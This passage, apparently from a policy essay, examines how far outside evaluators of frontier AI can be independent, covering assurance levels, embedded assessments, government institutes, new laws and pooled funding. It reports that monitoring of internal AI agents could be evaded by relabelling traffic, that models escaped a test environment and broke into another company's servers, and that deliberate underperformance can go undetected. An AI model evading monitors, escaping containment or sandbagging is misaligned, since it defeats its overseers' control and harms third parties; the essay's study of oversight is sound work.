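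AEF-1 is strongest on publication. An evaluator that followed it could not have agreed to hide who paid for FrontierMath. But AEF-1 doesn't stop a developer from choosing and paying its evaluator, and its five requirements don't include an outside check on the evaluator's work. The evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, and Kalkar and colleagues report that no institution yet exists to accredit them.

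SecureBio also keeps some tasks that it doesn't share with any outside organisation, and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the others. It reports only summary results, so that developers can't target individual tasks, and it doesn't give them the solutions to its private tests. But when the model runs on the developer's servers, the protection still depends partly on a contract that forbids training on the tasks.

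### AVERI's assurance levels

An evaluator may follow every rule in AEF-1 and still have to believe much of what the developer tells it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit relies on the developer's word:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, with limited access and a focus on particular AI systems. They recommend it as a minimum for all leading developers.
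- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers more of the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 would take still less on trust, but isn't feasible yet.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

The Zero Energy test would probably count as Level 1, because AISI depended on OpenAI to supply the right model. A higher level would mainly support two of the six claims: that the developer hadn't seen the test, and that the result applies to the model in use. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which would help support the claim about the model in use.

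The levels measure how far the auditor has to trust the developer, not how far outsiders have to trust the auditor. An auditor with Level 4 access could still use a test with a faulty answer key. To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for the easiest terms, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in more of it, but that is a weak reason to reject the scale.

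### Working inside the developer's offices

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer with access similar to its staff's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitored the AI agents it used internally. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so anyone could avoid the monitors by changing a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of the company's systems.

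The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

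Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI has similarly committed to employee-like access. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has also partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Accenture already had a business helping companies use Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess.

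Embedded evaluators could help check that the developer hasn't trained on a secret test, which is one of the hardest claims to verify. SecureBio puts canary strings, unique sequences of characters, into its test files and looks for public copies. An embedded evaluator could search the developer's training data for these strings. A cheating developer could delete them, so the evaluator might also search for long passages from the questions. To avoid revealing the passages, it could bring only their hashes and compare these with hashes of passages in the training data. This would be better evidence than the developer's promise, but it would miss reworded questions, and the evaluator would need to know that it was searching all of the data.

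### Does needing access make evaluators too polite?

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the companies it evaluates. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected the project's design. For example, the project included a "silent exit option" that would let a company withdraw without publicity. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, readers would not have known.

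Control over the text can have a similar effect. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report, but it removed some supporting details without marking each cut. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work and its terms. The evaluators explained how much the cuts mattered, and METR reported serious weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. So depending on companies for access hasn't stopped METR from criticising them, though outsiders can't see what it might have written without that dependence.

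Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep control of the text, and let developers remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. Amodei has proposed similar limits, under which Anthropic could remove trade secrets or security details but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" can be read broadly, so a neutral person should settle disputes about it. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator with binding powers for access disputes. They would also let an evaluator conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company couldn't improve its result by withholding information.

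A legal right of access is a stronger remedy, because the evaluator doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomes powers for the European Commission to access everything a developer's employees can see. The developer would have fewer ways to punish an evaluator for a bad result if the secret test were run under such powers.

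### Do outsiders have the expertise and the equipment?

AI companies can reasonably object that their own staff know their models best. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of leading developers, treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal testing, to be used where appropriate. The outside evaluator METR conceded part of this point when it tested o3, warning that it had limited information about the model and that its method could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

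Developers are largely responsible for the limited information, so it is an argument for giving evaluators more access. The shortage of skilled people is harder to fix. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers who can judge increasingly complex safety arguments. Many evaluators therefore come from the same small circle as the people they assess. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the two groups often share friends and ideas about which risks matter, and this can narrow what evaluators look for even when no money changes hands.

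Excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would leave too few experts. Waiting periods, disclosure and proof of competence seem more practical. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip simulated cases into their analysts' ordinary work, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. For a secret test, that could mean giving a grader some answers whose correct marks are already known, mixed in with the rest, which would test the grader without showing the questions to anyone new.

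Some evaluators have the expertise but can't run the tests. Adan and colleagues distinguish between authority over a test's design and authority over the infrastructure, such as computers, money and access to models. In the 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa that they examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. This is a small selection of well-documented projects, but the pattern also appeared in three joint exercises by government AI institutes, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Swahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

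If several governments' institutes check one another by comparing scores from their own secret tests, each institute needs its own access to the model for the comparison to be independent. If one institute runs everybody's questions, it sees all the tests, and a mistake in its set-up could affect every score.

### When the evaluator is a government

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but their governments may want their own country's AI industry to succeed, or want to use the models in defence. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of AI institutes. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly using private tests, and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign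 AI.

The findings may have been right. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other researchers could run their own tests, although they couldn't repeat CAISI's private ones. A result from a government's secret test deserves most trust when it goes against what that government would like to find. In this respect, a US agency's report that an American model is dangerous is more convincing than its report that a Chinese model is.

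Unlike private evaluators, governments can handle classified information about weapons, and their staff don't depend on the next contract. Statistical offices show how a government can protect its own experts from pressure, for example by fixing release dates in advance. An institute could have a foreign partner re-grade its stored answers. Allied governments might share some interests, so at least one checker should come from outside government.

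### What laws and commitments require

The law now partly governs outside evaluation, although most of the rules are new and several don't apply yet. Kalkar and colleagues list the US state laws in the table. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an expert body that a state approves to check AI systems.

| Rule | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories arrange outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Now |
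| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Would-be IVOs must get state approval, but developers don't have to use one | By 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | By 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A voluntary trial with up to five approved IVOs | Passed in May 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful | Passed in April 2026 |

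The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). They can skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Who qualifies is still unclear. In June, the European Commission's AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications it should require (*Call for participants*, 2026).

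Illinois has the firmest rule in the United States, but it requires each developer to "retain" its own auditor, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. It checks whether the developer has complied with the law, but it doesn't necessarily test the model.

Connecticut's trial gives companies a reason to look for a lenient verifier, because a company that passes can use the verification to support its defence in a civil lawsuit. The state can limit this by choosing the approved organisations carefully, but a company could still pick the most lenient of the five.

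The Trump administration and leading AI companies have also endorsed a voluntary accord. Kalkar and colleagues criticise it as self-regulation that could weaken independent verification, because the companies would keep choosing and paying their own evaluators.

Congress is considering stronger rules. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed IVO.

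### Paying evaluators from a common pool

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay into a common fund, much as drug companies pay fees that support the FDA's reviews. An administrator controlled by neither the companies nor the evaluators would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat checks, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. This closely resembles the Gujarat system. Some of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that might be hired as evaluators, but the proposal would also expose those organisations to more scrutiny.

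A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pool their money, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and supply the first funds. No evaluator would depend on a single company. But if the Forum, which is the developers' association, kept control of the fund, evaluators would have to worry about offending all the developers at once.

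Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, shows a partial solution. Meta put $130 million into a trust and can't take it back, and the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. But the money was meant to last six years, and the board still relies on Meta to add more. A legal duty to pay would avoid that problem.

Random assignment is harder to copy. In Gujarat, any competent auditor could measure the same chimney in the same way. Each evaluator with a secret AI test has its own questions, so if the fund randomly assigned OpenAI to one evaluator and Google to another, nobody could compare the two scores. Giving all the evaluators the same test would make the scores comparable, but it would also make a leak more likely.

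The fund could instead let one evaluator test every developer's model and choose a second at random to check its work. The second would read a sample of the questions and re-mark the stored answers, for a fixed fee regardless of what it found. Only one more organisation would see those questions. But if only three or four organisations are qualified to check questions about pathogens, they will soon be checking one another, and each may be lenient with an evaluator that will be checking its work next year. The fund could therefore test the checkers too, using answers with known marks, and publish how many errors each one missed.
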